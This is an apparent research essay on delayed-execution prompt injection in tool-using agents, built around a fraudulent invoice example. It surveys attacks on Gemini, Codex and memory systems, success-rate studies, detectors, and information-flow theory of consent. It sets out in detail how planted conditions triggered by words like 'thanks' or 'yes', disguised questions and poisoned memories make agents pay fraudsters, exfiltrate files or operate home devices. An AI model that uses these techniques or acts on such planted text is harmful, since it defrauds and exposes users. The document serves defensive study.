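# Preserving the provenance of intent across turns in tool-using language agents

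## An action planned in one turn and approved in a later one

A language agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. People connect agents to their email, files, calendars and bank accounts, and the agents act by calling tools, which are functions that search a mailbox, open a web page or make a payment, for example. Some tool calls only fetch information, while others have an effect, meaning a lasting change in the world such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file.

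Before an agent causes an effect, someone entitled to permit the action must have permitted it with its specific target and arguments. When a person fills in a bank transfer by hand, the permission and the action happen together. With an agent, they can happen at different times. The agent may form a plan while reading text from strangers and carry it out minutes later, after its user has typed a few words that seem to agree. The system needs a way to tell whether those words authorized the action.

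### The loop, the roles and the history

The model at the centre of an agent only turns text into more text. A program around it, the harness, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and stores its history. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a reply to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model replies. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does until the next user message.

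When the user writes again, the harness sends the model the whole conversation, including earlier tool calls and their results, with the new message at the end. An email that the agent opened in the first turn is therefore still in the model's input in the second and third turns. Codex also sends back the model's earlier reasoning, in encrypted form, and the user sees at most a summary of it. A plan can therefore pass from one turn to the next without appearing in any reply. When a conversation nears the limit on how much text the model can take in, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, so in a later turn the model may work from a condensed version of the email instead of the email itself.

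Each message in the history has a role, a label for its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, distinguishes five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from the programs the model calls. The application sets these labels, and the model cannot change them. The labels also determine authority, with system messages outranking developer messages, which outrank user messages. Assistant messages, tool messages, quoted text and attached files have no authority unless someone who has authority delegates some to them. For example, a user who asks a coding agent to add a feature implicitly delegates a little authority to the project's instruction files.

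A message's role shows which channel its text came through, but not necessarily who wrote it. Codex inserts a message with the user role that describes the current folder, though no user typed it. OpenAI describes the user role as partly a "catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Users also paste web pages into their own messages, and an assistant message can repeat a stranger's sentence word for word. The provenance of a value, plan or message is the fuller record of the sources it derives from, and roles supply only a small part of that record.

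### Instructions from strangers

Much of what an agent reads is untrusted content, meaning text that neither the user nor the operator wrote, such as web pages, emails and tool results. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in this content so that the agent follows them as if the user had given them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate can attack this system without having access to it, by hiding a line of text in a CV that tells the model to approve the CV for interview.

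David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack on databases, in which someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by fixing the command in advance and leaving slots for the values, which the database engine never executes. A language model has no such slots, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from all the text so far, whether that text is an instruction or an invoice. In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

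Role labels are supposed to make up for the missing boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether they do in four models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on those activations. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. The classifier still gave a probability of 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, that the text was a user's, so these models represent text that sounds like a user in almost the same way as text that a user sent.

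The same measurement predicted whether an attack on an agent would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the success rate rose from 2 per cent when the planted command registered least as user text to 70 per cent when it registered most. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may distinguish between roles better.

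Models have become better at resisting planted commands. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic, no attack on its Claude Opus 5 model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent, down from 5.5 per cent for the previous model. Even a low success rate can still be enough for a fraudster who writes to thousands of firms, and better resistance to planted commands does not help against fraudulent emails that contain no command.

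In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an emailed request for a travel refund, with a note that the head of department has approved it. The note is acceptable as an instruction, provided the approval actually happened. To test this kind of manipulation, they wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause, with one version claiming that the recipient's assistant already had authority to act and the other making an ordinary request. Two injection detectors from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance. The detectors could not check the claim because they were given only the email, and whether the claim is true depends on what the user has permitted.

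The agents also did badly. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, still sent a reply in 54.0 per cent of cases if the email claimed authority and 49.8 per cent if it did not. For SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection, the figures were 88.2 and 85.1 per cent respectively. Newer models may well do better. The paper's more general argument, which does not depend on the model, is that a rule rejecting every unverified claim in an email also rejects true ones, such as a supplier's notice that it has changed banks, while a rule accepting them exposes the agent to anyone who can write a plausible email.

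### The Birch invoice

The user's later message is, for most purposes, trusted. The plan that it appears to approve may come from someone else. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, have a notation that makes the difficulty easy to see. Slightly simplified, it treats each tool call as the output of one function:

T = A(S, U, H, C)

Suppose an agent retrieves a hostile email during the first turn. By the second turn, the user has sent a new message and the email has become part of the history of earlier calls and results. It can still influence which tool the agent calls and with what arguments. In delayed execution, an injected instruction has no visible effect when the agent reads it but takes effect in a later turn.

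In this section's running example, a user who keeps a firm's accounts has an agent that can search the mailbox, look up supplier records and make bank payments. The user asks for a summary of unpaid invoices. The agent finds a genuine invoice for 4,200 euros from Birch, a real supplier. It also finds a fraudulent email, made to look as if Birch had sent it, that gives a new bank account for the payment. The conversation can then continue in five ways.

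1. The agent replies with its summary. The user says "thanks", and the agent pays 4,200 euros to the new account.
2. The agent's reply proposes a payment and names Birch and the amount, but leaves out that the account has changed. The user says "yes, go ahead".
3. The agent's reply shows the new account number in full and identifies the email that it came from. The user says "yes".
4. The user types the whole instruction: the payee, the amount and the fraudulent account number.
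5. The user approves payment to Birch's genuine account. Before the money moves, either the user withdraws the approval or Birch's entry in the supplier records changes.

If the agent pays in Cases 1 to 4, it makes the same tool call each time, with the same payee, amount and account number, so the bank cannot tell the cases apart. They differ only in what the user saw and typed earlier, and a system can treat them differently only if it has kept some record of that. The choice of tool does not reveal an attack either. Ying and colleagues describe this pattern in email, where the user did ask for a message and the attacker changes only the recipient.

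In Case 2, the approval and the payment details come from three sources. The user's "yes" has authority under OpenAI's scheme, but it doesn't specify a payee, amount or account. The model's previous reply gives the payee and amount, but it has no authority because it is the model's own output. The account number comes from the email, which also has no authority and which the user may never have opened. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of the field, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping two separate maps for situations like this. One traces who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and the other traces where content came from and where it can flow. They say the system should consult both maps and make its decision at the moment of the tool call.

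*SoK*, another survey (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), describes an attack as a chain in which a corrupted belief leads to an intention, a permission happens to cover that intention, and the agent acts. In the Birch case, the belief about the account forms in the first turn, and the intention to pay may form then too. Any permission comes in the second turn.

Standard advice calls for human approval but doesn't address how to establish what was approved. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that human approval stay mandatory for payments, data exports and destructive operations. Case 1 raises the question of whether any approval took place, but in the other four cases a human approved or ordered something, and the dispute is over what. OpenAI comes closer to addressing this by telling its models to lean towards asking for confirmation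 before any costly action if the provenance of an instruction is unclear. One of its examples is a web page that the user gave authority to and that an adversary has altered since the user last checked it.

The usual tests are also limited. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test environment that researchers still rely on in 2026. It simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and an online bank, all filled with dummy data, and plants injected text where an outsider could realistically have written, such as the body of an email. Pairing each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker's goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases, 144 of them in the bank; *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairings at over 900. Ordinary code then checks the environment to see whether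 the attacker's goal was achieved, which avoids relying on a second model that the same injection might fool.

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file, which is close to the Birch example. But each AgentDojo test starts from a single user instruction, so the agent has no later "thanks" or "yes" to interpret. And a check of where the money ended up would give Cases 1 to 4 the same score.

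Older areas of computer science have dealt with similar problems. A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault occurs when a condition changes after a program checks it but before the program relies on it, much as Birch's record may change between the user's approval and the payment. A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it in a stated way, whereas the "yes" in Case 2 grants permission without identifying the account. A transaction groups operations so that either all of them take effect or none do. Its commit is the last moment at which the system can still withhold an effect, which makes it a natural point for a payment agent to recheck what the user approved.

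## How instructions read in one turn take effect in a later one

Delayed execution takes two forms, which match the first two Birch cases. In the first, the planted text gives an instruction of the form "when the user says X, do Y", where X is something the user is likely to say anyway. The agent reads this, finishes its current task and does Y once the user says X. A fraudster who put such an instruction in the Birch email could bring about Case 1, in which the user says "thanks" and the agent pays. In the second, the planted text leads the agent to suggest the action in its reply, and the user accepts, as in Case 2.

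A waiting condition treats the user's words only as a signal, whatever they mean, whereas a user who accepts a proposal does agree to something, though perhaps not to what the agent then does. A proposal also needs no planted instruction. The Birch email only has to give a false account number, and an agent trying to be helpful may compose the proposal itself.

### Gemini's same-turn rule

In November 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested Bard, the Google assistant now called Gemini. *Google Gemini*, a 2024 post on his blog Embrace The Red, reports that planted text could make the assistant call its flight, hotel and YouTube tools straight away, but not the Workspace tool, which reads the user's email and documents. Rehberger concluded that Google withheld this tool in any turn where the assistant had read untrusted content.

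The restriction applied only within the turn in which the assistant read untrusted content. Rehberger wrote an email containing an instruction for the assistant to follow when the user made their next request, whatever it was. The assistant displayed the email, and when the user sent another message, it called the Workspace tool and brought a private document into the chat. The email was still in the conversation history, but the assistant had read no new untrusted content in the second turn, so the rule did not apply. The damage was limited because Google had already blocked one way the assistant could have leaked the document, through an image link. Rehberger warned that the technique would become serious if Google added tools that could write or post.

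Google later gave Gemini a memory that carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) describes an attack on this memory much like Case 2. The user asks Gemini to summarize a document. The summary includes a planted condition and ends by asking whether the user would like to learn more about the subject. When the user says "yes", Gemini saves false facts about the user to its memory.

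However, the question had nothing to do with the action, and the condition listed both "yes" and "no" as triggers. A user who declined the offer would have set off the same tool call, so the reply can hardly count as permission. Google assessed the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. Rehberger recommended requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive tool call once a conversation contains untrusted content. This would extend the same-turn rule to the rest of the conversation, but require confirmation instead of blocking the call outright.

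### Calendar invitations and Google's response

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used the technique on tools with physical effects. Gemini had a central model, the orchestrator, which handed tasks to specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and phone apps. Google had isolated these agents by keeping each one's context private and letting only the orchestrator launch them, so text in a calendar entry could not directly start the home agent. But the calendar agent returned its output, including meeting titles, to the orchestrator.

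The researchers therefore put a condition in the title of a meeting invitation so that the action would wait for a later message from the user. When the user asked about upcoming meetings and then thanked the assistant, the orchestrator launched the home agent, which turned on a boiler or opened the windows. In other demonstrations, the assistant deleted a calendar event, joined a Zoom call with the camera on, or sent the titles of the user's meetings to an outside server. The paper describes 14 such scenarios, and the attacker needs to know only the victim's email address. Nassi and colleagues rated 73 per cent of the threats as high risk or worse, using a scale they adapted from a car-security standard.

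*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes delayed invocation as a way around plan-then-execute, a broader design in which the agent settles its plan before it reads untrusted content and may not change the plan afterwards. A planted condition only has to reach the orchestrator's context and still be there when the user's next message starts a new plan, so it does not need to change the current one.

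Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (June 2025) lists five layers of defence, two of which apply directly to delayed execution. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove them before Gemini answers. Gemini also asks the user to confirm risky actions. In Google's example, when a user asks to delete all of Saturday's events, Gemini lists the three it has found and waits for approval. Unlike the old restriction, neither measure lapses when the user sends a new message.

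A researcher at the security firm SafeBreach then tested the new defences on Gemini's voice assistant. According to the firm's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), the assistant refused the known form of the attack every time, but it opened a window if it had first asked whether the user wanted this and the user had said "yes". The researcher inferred that Google's check compares the user's last message with the assistant's last output. Such a check would stop Case 1, because "thanks" does not answer any question about a payment.

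This defense would not stop Case 2, and the researcher got past it by turning the attack into a proposal. The assistant asked the real question in a form the user would not understand or hear, next to a harmless question that the user would notice and understand. The conversation history then recorded a "yes" to the question about the window, although the user had agreed only to the harmless one. SafeBreach reported this in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that an improved classifier blocked the attacks.

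### Waiting instructions compared with immediate ones

The Gemini reports show that delayed execution works, but not how much the delay itself helps an attacker. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 896 matched pairs of planted texts. Both texts in a pair had the same malicious goal and appeared in the same document, but in one the action was to happen immediately, and in the other only after the user gave a certain phrase.

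The tests ran in AgentDojo's simulated environments, with two turns instead of one. In the first turn, the agent did a harmless task that involved reading the document. In the second, the user sent the trigger phrase. Agents given the immediate version received the same second message, so both versions had two chances to work. The researchers counted an attack as successful only when the agent called the tool the attacker's goal required and the call ran.

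Across seven models, the waiting version succeeded in 16.5 per cent of runs on average and the immediate version in 2.4 per cent.

| Model | Immediate instruction (%) | Waiting instruction (%) | Waiting instruction, acted on in second turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0 | 19.4 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 18.6 | 12.8 |
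| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

No model acted on an immediate instruction in the second turn, so the advantage of the waiting version comes from its wording, not from having an extra turn to take effect. Llama-3.1-8B is a partial exception, since it acted on 10.3 per cent of the waiting instructions as soon as it read them.

Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that delay helps attackers most against models that refuse immediate instructions. Their results support this only in part. Four models never acted on an immediate instruction, but they acted on delayed ones at rates ranging from 2.1 per cent for the two Qwen models to 34.2 per cent for Grok-4.20. A developer can therefore infer little about how a model will handle delayed instructions from its resistance to immediate ones.

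How often the agents acted depended heavily on the trigger. Grok-4.20 acted in 59.6 per cent of runs when the trigger was a conversational closing such as "thanks" or "bye", but in only 19.3 per cent when it was a verb naming a task for the agent. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 24.6 and 5.3 per cent. This is a concern for Case 1, because people often thank their assistants and rarely mean it as an instruction. Payments were also among the vulnerable actions. When the goal was financial fraud, Llama-3.1-70B acted in 42 per cent of runs, Grok-4.20 in 36 per cent and GPT-4.1 in 25 per cent, while the Qwen models never did. The trigger appeared in every test, so an attack that depends on a rarer phrase would succeed less often than these rates suggest.

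The researchers also tested nine commercial products in August 2026, running each version 30 times on each product. For the coding agents, they planted the text in a file in a code repository, asked the agent to read the files, and then sent a harmless message containing the trigger. A trial succeeded if private data that the researchers had planted reached a server they controlled. The waiting version succeeded in 43 per cent of trials with OpenAI's Codex, 50 per cent with Claude Code and 83 per cent with Google's Gemini CLI. The immediate version did not exceed 3 per cent on any product. With 30 trials the estimates are rough, and the true rate for Codex could plausibly be between 27 and 61 per cent. On Google Assistant, the waiting version succeeded in half of its trials, nine months after Google had confirmed its fix. The goals there included controlling home devices and deleting calendar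 events.

Several of the tested models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and many of the commercial products ran on cheap, fast models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Stronger models do well in general injection tests, as the Opus 5 results reported by The Decoder show. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's tests of instructions hidden in content, attacks on the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded 2.94 to 3.77 per cent of the time on average. Neither report gives separate figures for instructions that wait for a later turn. A low general rate may not apply to both forms, since Grok-4.20's rate was 0 per cent for one and 34.2 per cent for the other.

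### Why defences that work within a turn fail in the next

Training a model to resist injection helps less against instructions that wait for a later turn than against immediate ones. Szczepaniak and colleagues ran a further 2,002 pairs on Llama 3.3 70B and on SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist injection. The ordinary model acted on 18.7 per cent of immediate instructions and 27.5 per cent of waiting ones. SecAlign acted on none of the immediate instructions but on 11.8 per cent of the waiting ones, always in the second turn.

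SecAlign trains the model to treat any instruction in its data channel, the part of the input that holds tool results, as mere content. According to Szczepaniak and colleagues, this protection fails in the second turn because the planted text is now in the conversation history, which the model treats as trusted, and the newest input is a genuine user message. The timing of the failures fits this explanation, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. Further training on examples of the two-turn attack lowered the rate only to 9.6 per cent, and it then rose to 10.4 per cent as training continued.

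Gemini's original restriction and plan-then-execute have a similar gap. Both control what the agent may do while it handles untrusted content, but they reset at the user's next message, even though the content is still in the model's input. Keeping the restriction in place for as long as the content remains could close the gap, but in the Birch example, an agent that had searched the mailbox could then make no payments for the rest of the conversation, not even to genuine suppliers.

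### Activation in a later conversation

If an assistant has long-term memory, a planted instruction can also outlast the conversation. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests an email assistant with four kinds of memory, from a list of saved facts to a searchable archive of past conversations. The assistant reads one malicious email, then has 100 ordinary conversations before the user brings up a sensitive subject, such as tax or health. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails the user's private details to the attacker.

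The attack succeeded in 80 to 100 per cent of runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 to 85 per cent with GPT-5-mini, depending on the type of memory. An automated search had refined each email against the memory system it targeted, so these rates apply to a determined attacker who can practise on a copy of the assistant.

Das and colleagues point out that the harness adds saved memories to the system prompt when a new conversation starts. A stranger's text thus moves from tool results, which have no authority, to the most trusted part of the input, usually without a label showing where it came from.

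They also tested four defences. Saving only the user's own messages left attack success rates of 0 to 10 per cent, and saving nothing from conversations in which the assistant had read email left 0 to 5 per cent. Limiting each memory to 80 characters was unreliable, and Gemini still failed in 85 per cent of runs for one type of memory. The strictest defence marks everything that comes from email as tainted, carries the mark into memory, and blocks sending in any conversation that contains tainted material.

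This last defence is essentially the repair suggested above, extended across conversations. It stopped every attack, and Das and colleagues prove that it must, as long as the marks are never lost. But it made the assistant much less useful. For Gemini with a searchable archive, average success on ordinary tasks fell from 99 to 71 per cent, and the assistant could no longer read an email and reply to it without manual intervention.

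In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested 29 newer models in October 2026. In the test, the user asks the agent to find the company's compliance rules and save them to memory. A planted document contains a false rule that all outgoing email must also go to an outside auditor, who is really the attacker. After two unrelated conversations, the user asks the agent to draft a project update.

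Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash emailed the attacker in all 10 of their runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 8 of 40. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. They rarely saved the attacker's address, and then only as part of a security warning. Opus 5 gave no usable result because a content filter ended the conversation as soon as the agent retrieved the document.

GPT-5.6 Sol also never emailed the attacker in 40 runs, although it had saved the address in 33 of them. But the user had asked only for a draft, and the model hardly ever emailed anyone. When Leong changed the final request so that the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.6 Sol emailed the attacker in 5 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4, which had never emailed the attacker with the original request, did so in all 20. A model can therefore appear safe in a test because it had no occasion to act. The tools in these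 experiments were simulated, most models had only 10 runs, and the user had asked the agent to save whatever rules it found. The rates may be lower when the user asks only for a summary, as in the Birch example.

### Detecting a waiting condition when the agent reads it

Szczepaniak and colleagues argue that the best time to stop a waiting instruction is before it enters the model's input. A condition followed by a command may get past a model's training, but its distinctive wording makes it easier for a separate program to spot. Their detector, DeFuse, is a small text classifier that scores each document in overlapping windows of 15 words. It flags the document if any window scores above a threshold, and typically takes about a millisecond per document.

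Without a detector, Llama 3.3 70B acted on 34.3 per cent of waiting instructions in this part of the study, which excluded runs that overflowed the model's input. With DeFuse set to flag 5 per cent of harmless tool results, the rate fell to 3.0 per cent. The researchers also aimed for a 1 per cent false-positive rate, but DeFuse's scores were bunched so tightly that the nearest workable threshold flagged only 0.10 per cent of harmless results, and 25.8 per cent of the attacks succeeded. A false-positive rate of 5 per cent is high for an agent that reads many tool results. If errors are independent, an agent that reads 20 harmless results has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

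Long documents make this worse. If p is the chance of a false alarm in one window, the chance for a document with N windows is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each window has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a 2,000-word document, with about 400 windows, has a 98 per cent chance of at least one. When the researchers chose a threshold using office emails and applied it to full-length documents, DeFuse flagged 46.0 per cent of harmless Wikipedia articles and 83.9 per cent of harmless government reports. An operator would therefore need to adjust the threshold for document length.

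The paper gives two figures for the share of waiting instructions that existing classifiers catch at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 catches 52.7 per cent on a fixed set of documents. For tool results from agent runs, the paper gives 18.8 per cent as the best result of any existing classifier. However, its detailed results for those runs are 17.6 per cent for Prompt Guard 2, 1.2 per cent for PIGuard and 56.6 per cent for PIShield, so 18.8 per cent cannot be the maximum.

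Retraining Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard on waiting instructions made them considerably more effective. At the 1 per cent target, 7.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against the retrained Prompt Guard 2 and 8.1 per cent against the retrained PIGuard, far fewer than against DeFuse.

Szczepaniak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test DeFuse against attackers who reword their conditions to avoid detection. DeFuse caught 88.0 per cent of instructions built from wording it had not seen in training, but nobody had designed that wording to evade it. Leong's results suggest that disguise can work well against small detectors. In 360 retrievals, neither a simple classifier nor a small language model flagged the false compliance rule, although three frontier models recognised it as malicious.

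Even a perfect detector of waiting conditions would deal only with Case 1, since the fraudulent email in Case 2 need not contain one.

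## What a later user message authorizes

In Case 2, the agent proposes paying Birch 4,200 euros, leaves out that the account has changed, and the user says "yes, go ahead". If the agent then pays the fraudster, its developer could defend the payment with a short argument:

1. The message came from the user.
2. The user is entitled to permit the payment.
3. The message expresses assent.
4. The assent refers to the pending payment.
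5. Therefore the user has authorized the payment.

Any agent that takes a "yes" in the chat as approval relies on this argument. All four premises look true in Case 2, yet the user never agreed to send money to the fraudster's account.

### The premises and the four cases

The first premise is that the user wrote the message. The user role doesn't establish this, because Codex also gives that role to some text that no user typed. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, point out that anyone who can write in an agent's chat can answer its questions there. They cite a test in which an outsider changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent treated the outsider as its owner, deleted its own memory and reassigned administrative access. The user typed each message in the Birch cases, so the first premise holds there.

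Entitlement depends on the action as well as the person. A bookkeeper with a payment limit of 1,000 euros could not authorize payment of this invoice, however clearly they asked. The Birch user keeps the firm's accounts and may make payments of this size, so the second premise holds too.

Case 1 fails at the third premise. "Thanks" acknowledges the summary and does not authorize anything, even if a planted instruction makes the word trigger a payment, just as "no" could trigger the attack on Gemini's memory.

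The fourth premise is ambiguous, and Case 2 depends on the ambiguity. "The pending payment" can mean the plan in the agent's context, which includes the new account number, or the payment as the agent described it in its reply, without that number. The user's "yes" clearly refers to a payment to Birch, but the user agreed only to the payment as described. The argument assumes that this agreement also authorizes the plan, although the description omits the account number, which determines who gets the money.

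The philosopher Onora O'Neill identified the same problem in medical consent. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), she argues that people consent to specific propositions that describe limited aspects of a situation, and that their consent does not transfer even to closely related propositions. The user accepted "Pay Birch 4,200 euros" but not the closely related "pay 4,200 euros to this account", even though an honest invoice would make the two equivalent in practice.

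European payment rules are similar. As Kodathala and colleagues describe them, a person approving a remote payment must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code stops working if either changes. In Case 2 the user saw a firm's name, but the bank sends money to an account number.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the user write the message? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
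| Does it refer to a payment? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it assent to or order that payment as described? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the description include the new account? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did the user authorize this exact payment? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The last two verdicts may seem too generous, because the user in Cases 3 and 4 has fallen for a fraud.

### Definitions based on the user's intent

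Two recent definitions of agent security try to capture the link between what a user wants and what an agent does. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, judge each action against an execution context:

C_t = (p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t, E_t, S_auth,t, G)

Here p is the user's request, Tr_{t−1} is the record of earlier actions and their results, M_t is the agent's memory and E_t is the state of the outside world. S_auth,t lists the sources the system has authenticated, and G records which sources may access which resources. An action is secure if the user authorized its objective, the action serves that objective, the instructions behind it come only from authenticated sources, and it stays within the limits on where information may flow. The same tool call can therefore be legitimate in one context and a violation in another, as in the Birch cases.

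However, p is the request that starts a task. In the paper's example, an agent looking for a dinner recipe asks the user to choose one, and the answer is recorded as an observation, just as a search result would be. In the Birch example, p is the request for a summary of unpaid invoices, and no payment serves that request. A developer could replace p with the latest message, but in Case 2 that message is "yes, go ahead", which has no objective until someone decides what it refers to. Nobody can apply the framework to a later message without first having an answer to the fourth premise.

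Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, start from a comparison with compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. A correct compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, and a correct agent should preserve the user's intent on its way to a tool call. They define intent-to-execution integrity as four properties that must all hold:

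- Instruction Integrity: every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user. If the user explicitly trusts outside content, for example by asking the agent to follow a recipe, that content may direct the agent within the scope the user gave it.
- Data Flow Integrity: the data in a tool call's arguments respects rules about where it came from and where it may go.
- Judgment Integrity: irrelevant material in untrusted data does not change the agent's decisions.
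- Tool Integrity: tools do what they declare and nothing else.

They state the third property as an equation:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

J is the agent's decision, q is the user's request, d is the untrusted data the agent has to read, and δ is any added material that would leave the correct answer unchanged. A fraudulent email doesn't change which account belongs to Birch, so Judgment Integrity arguably requires the agent to propose the same account whether or not the email is in the mailbox. An agent with this property would never fall for the fraud. Qu and colleagues accept that no current technique guarantees it, and present the definition as a target for measuring defences, much as formal verification sets a standard that few programs meet.

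The other properties don't settle Case 2. The payment traces back to the user's "yes", so it can pass Instruction Integrity. It violates Data Flow Integrity only if someone has written a rule against taking bank account numbers from email. That rule would also block Case 3, unless the user's approval of the displayed number counts as trusting it. Qu and colleagues allow for such delegation but don't explain how to determine how much a one-word reply authorizes.

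### Endorsement and its safeguards

Research on information flow, which tracks how data spreads through a program, describes more precisely what the user's "yes" is supposed to do. In information-flow systems, every value has a confidentiality label, which limits who may read it, and an integrity label, which shows how far its sources are trusted. Anything the program computes from a value inherits its labels. The strictest policy, noninterference, stops secret data from affecting public outputs and untrusted data from affecting trusted outputs.

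A payment agent could do very little under noninterference, because every invoice comes from outside the firm. Practical systems therefore allow two kinds of exception: declassification, which releases secret data to people who could not otherwise read it, and endorsement, which marks an untrusted value or plan as trusted. If a user's "yes" authorizes a payment to an account number taken from an email, it endorses that number.

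Attackers can exploit both exceptions. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a safeguard for declassification in 2001, called robust declassification. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain it with a one-line program:

if x then y := declassify(z)

The program copies the secret z into the public variable y when x is true. An attacker who can change x controls whether the secret is released, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls which secret is released. Declassification is robust if neither is possible, so that interfering with the program reveals no more than watching it.

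Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, added the matching safeguard for endorsement and illustrated it with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob each send a bid to an auctioneer they both trust. Suppose Alice bids 500 euros. In the flawed version of the program, neither bidder can read either bid until both agree to release it, which looks like a sensible precaution. But Bob can still have the program compute with Alice's bid without reading it:

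bob_bid := alice_bid + 1

The result, 501, is as secret as Alice's bid, so the calculation doesn't break any secrecy rule. The auctioneer then endorses 501 as Bob's bid and opens both bids. Bob wins by one euro, although he knew neither Alice's bid nor his own when he placed it.

Cecchetti and colleagues trace the flaw to the moment when the auctioneer endorses Bob's bid. The program treats 501 as Bob's own choice, although he could not have read it. Their rule, transparent endorsement, permits the endorsement of information only if its authors could read it. Simplified to sets of people, the condition for endorsing a value v is

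authors(v) ⊆ readers(v)

Bob is an author of his bid but cannot read it, so the rule forbids endorsing it. The programmer fixes this by letting each bidder read only their own bid. The rule then allows the endorsement. Bob can no longer derive his bid from Alice's, because the result would inherit the restriction on hers and the program would not store it where Bob could read it.

The flawed program had the stricter secrecy label, and Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) remark in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* that it is odd for more secrecy to make the auction less safe. They call Bob's trick mauling, which means changing untrusted data in a way that depends on data one may not be able to see. Nonmalleable information flow combines robust declassification and transparent endorsement. In their version, a program has this property if an attacker who can maul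 data gains nothing over one who cannot. They criticise the 2017 definition for depending on endorsement events marked inside the program, arguing that a security property should concern only behaviour that an outsider can observe.

### What the Birch user could have seen

The Birch user resembles Bob in one respect. In Case 2, the user supposedly approves a complete payment, including an account number that the reply did not show. But transparent endorsement, applied literally, doesn't forbid this, because the fraudster wrote the account number and could read it.

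The rule gives a useful answer only if the value to endorse is the user's approval, which the user wrote, rather than the account number. In Case 2, an approval of the whole payment would include an account number the user could not read, so the system should not treat the approval as covering the account. In Case 3, the reply showed the full number, so the approval can cover it.

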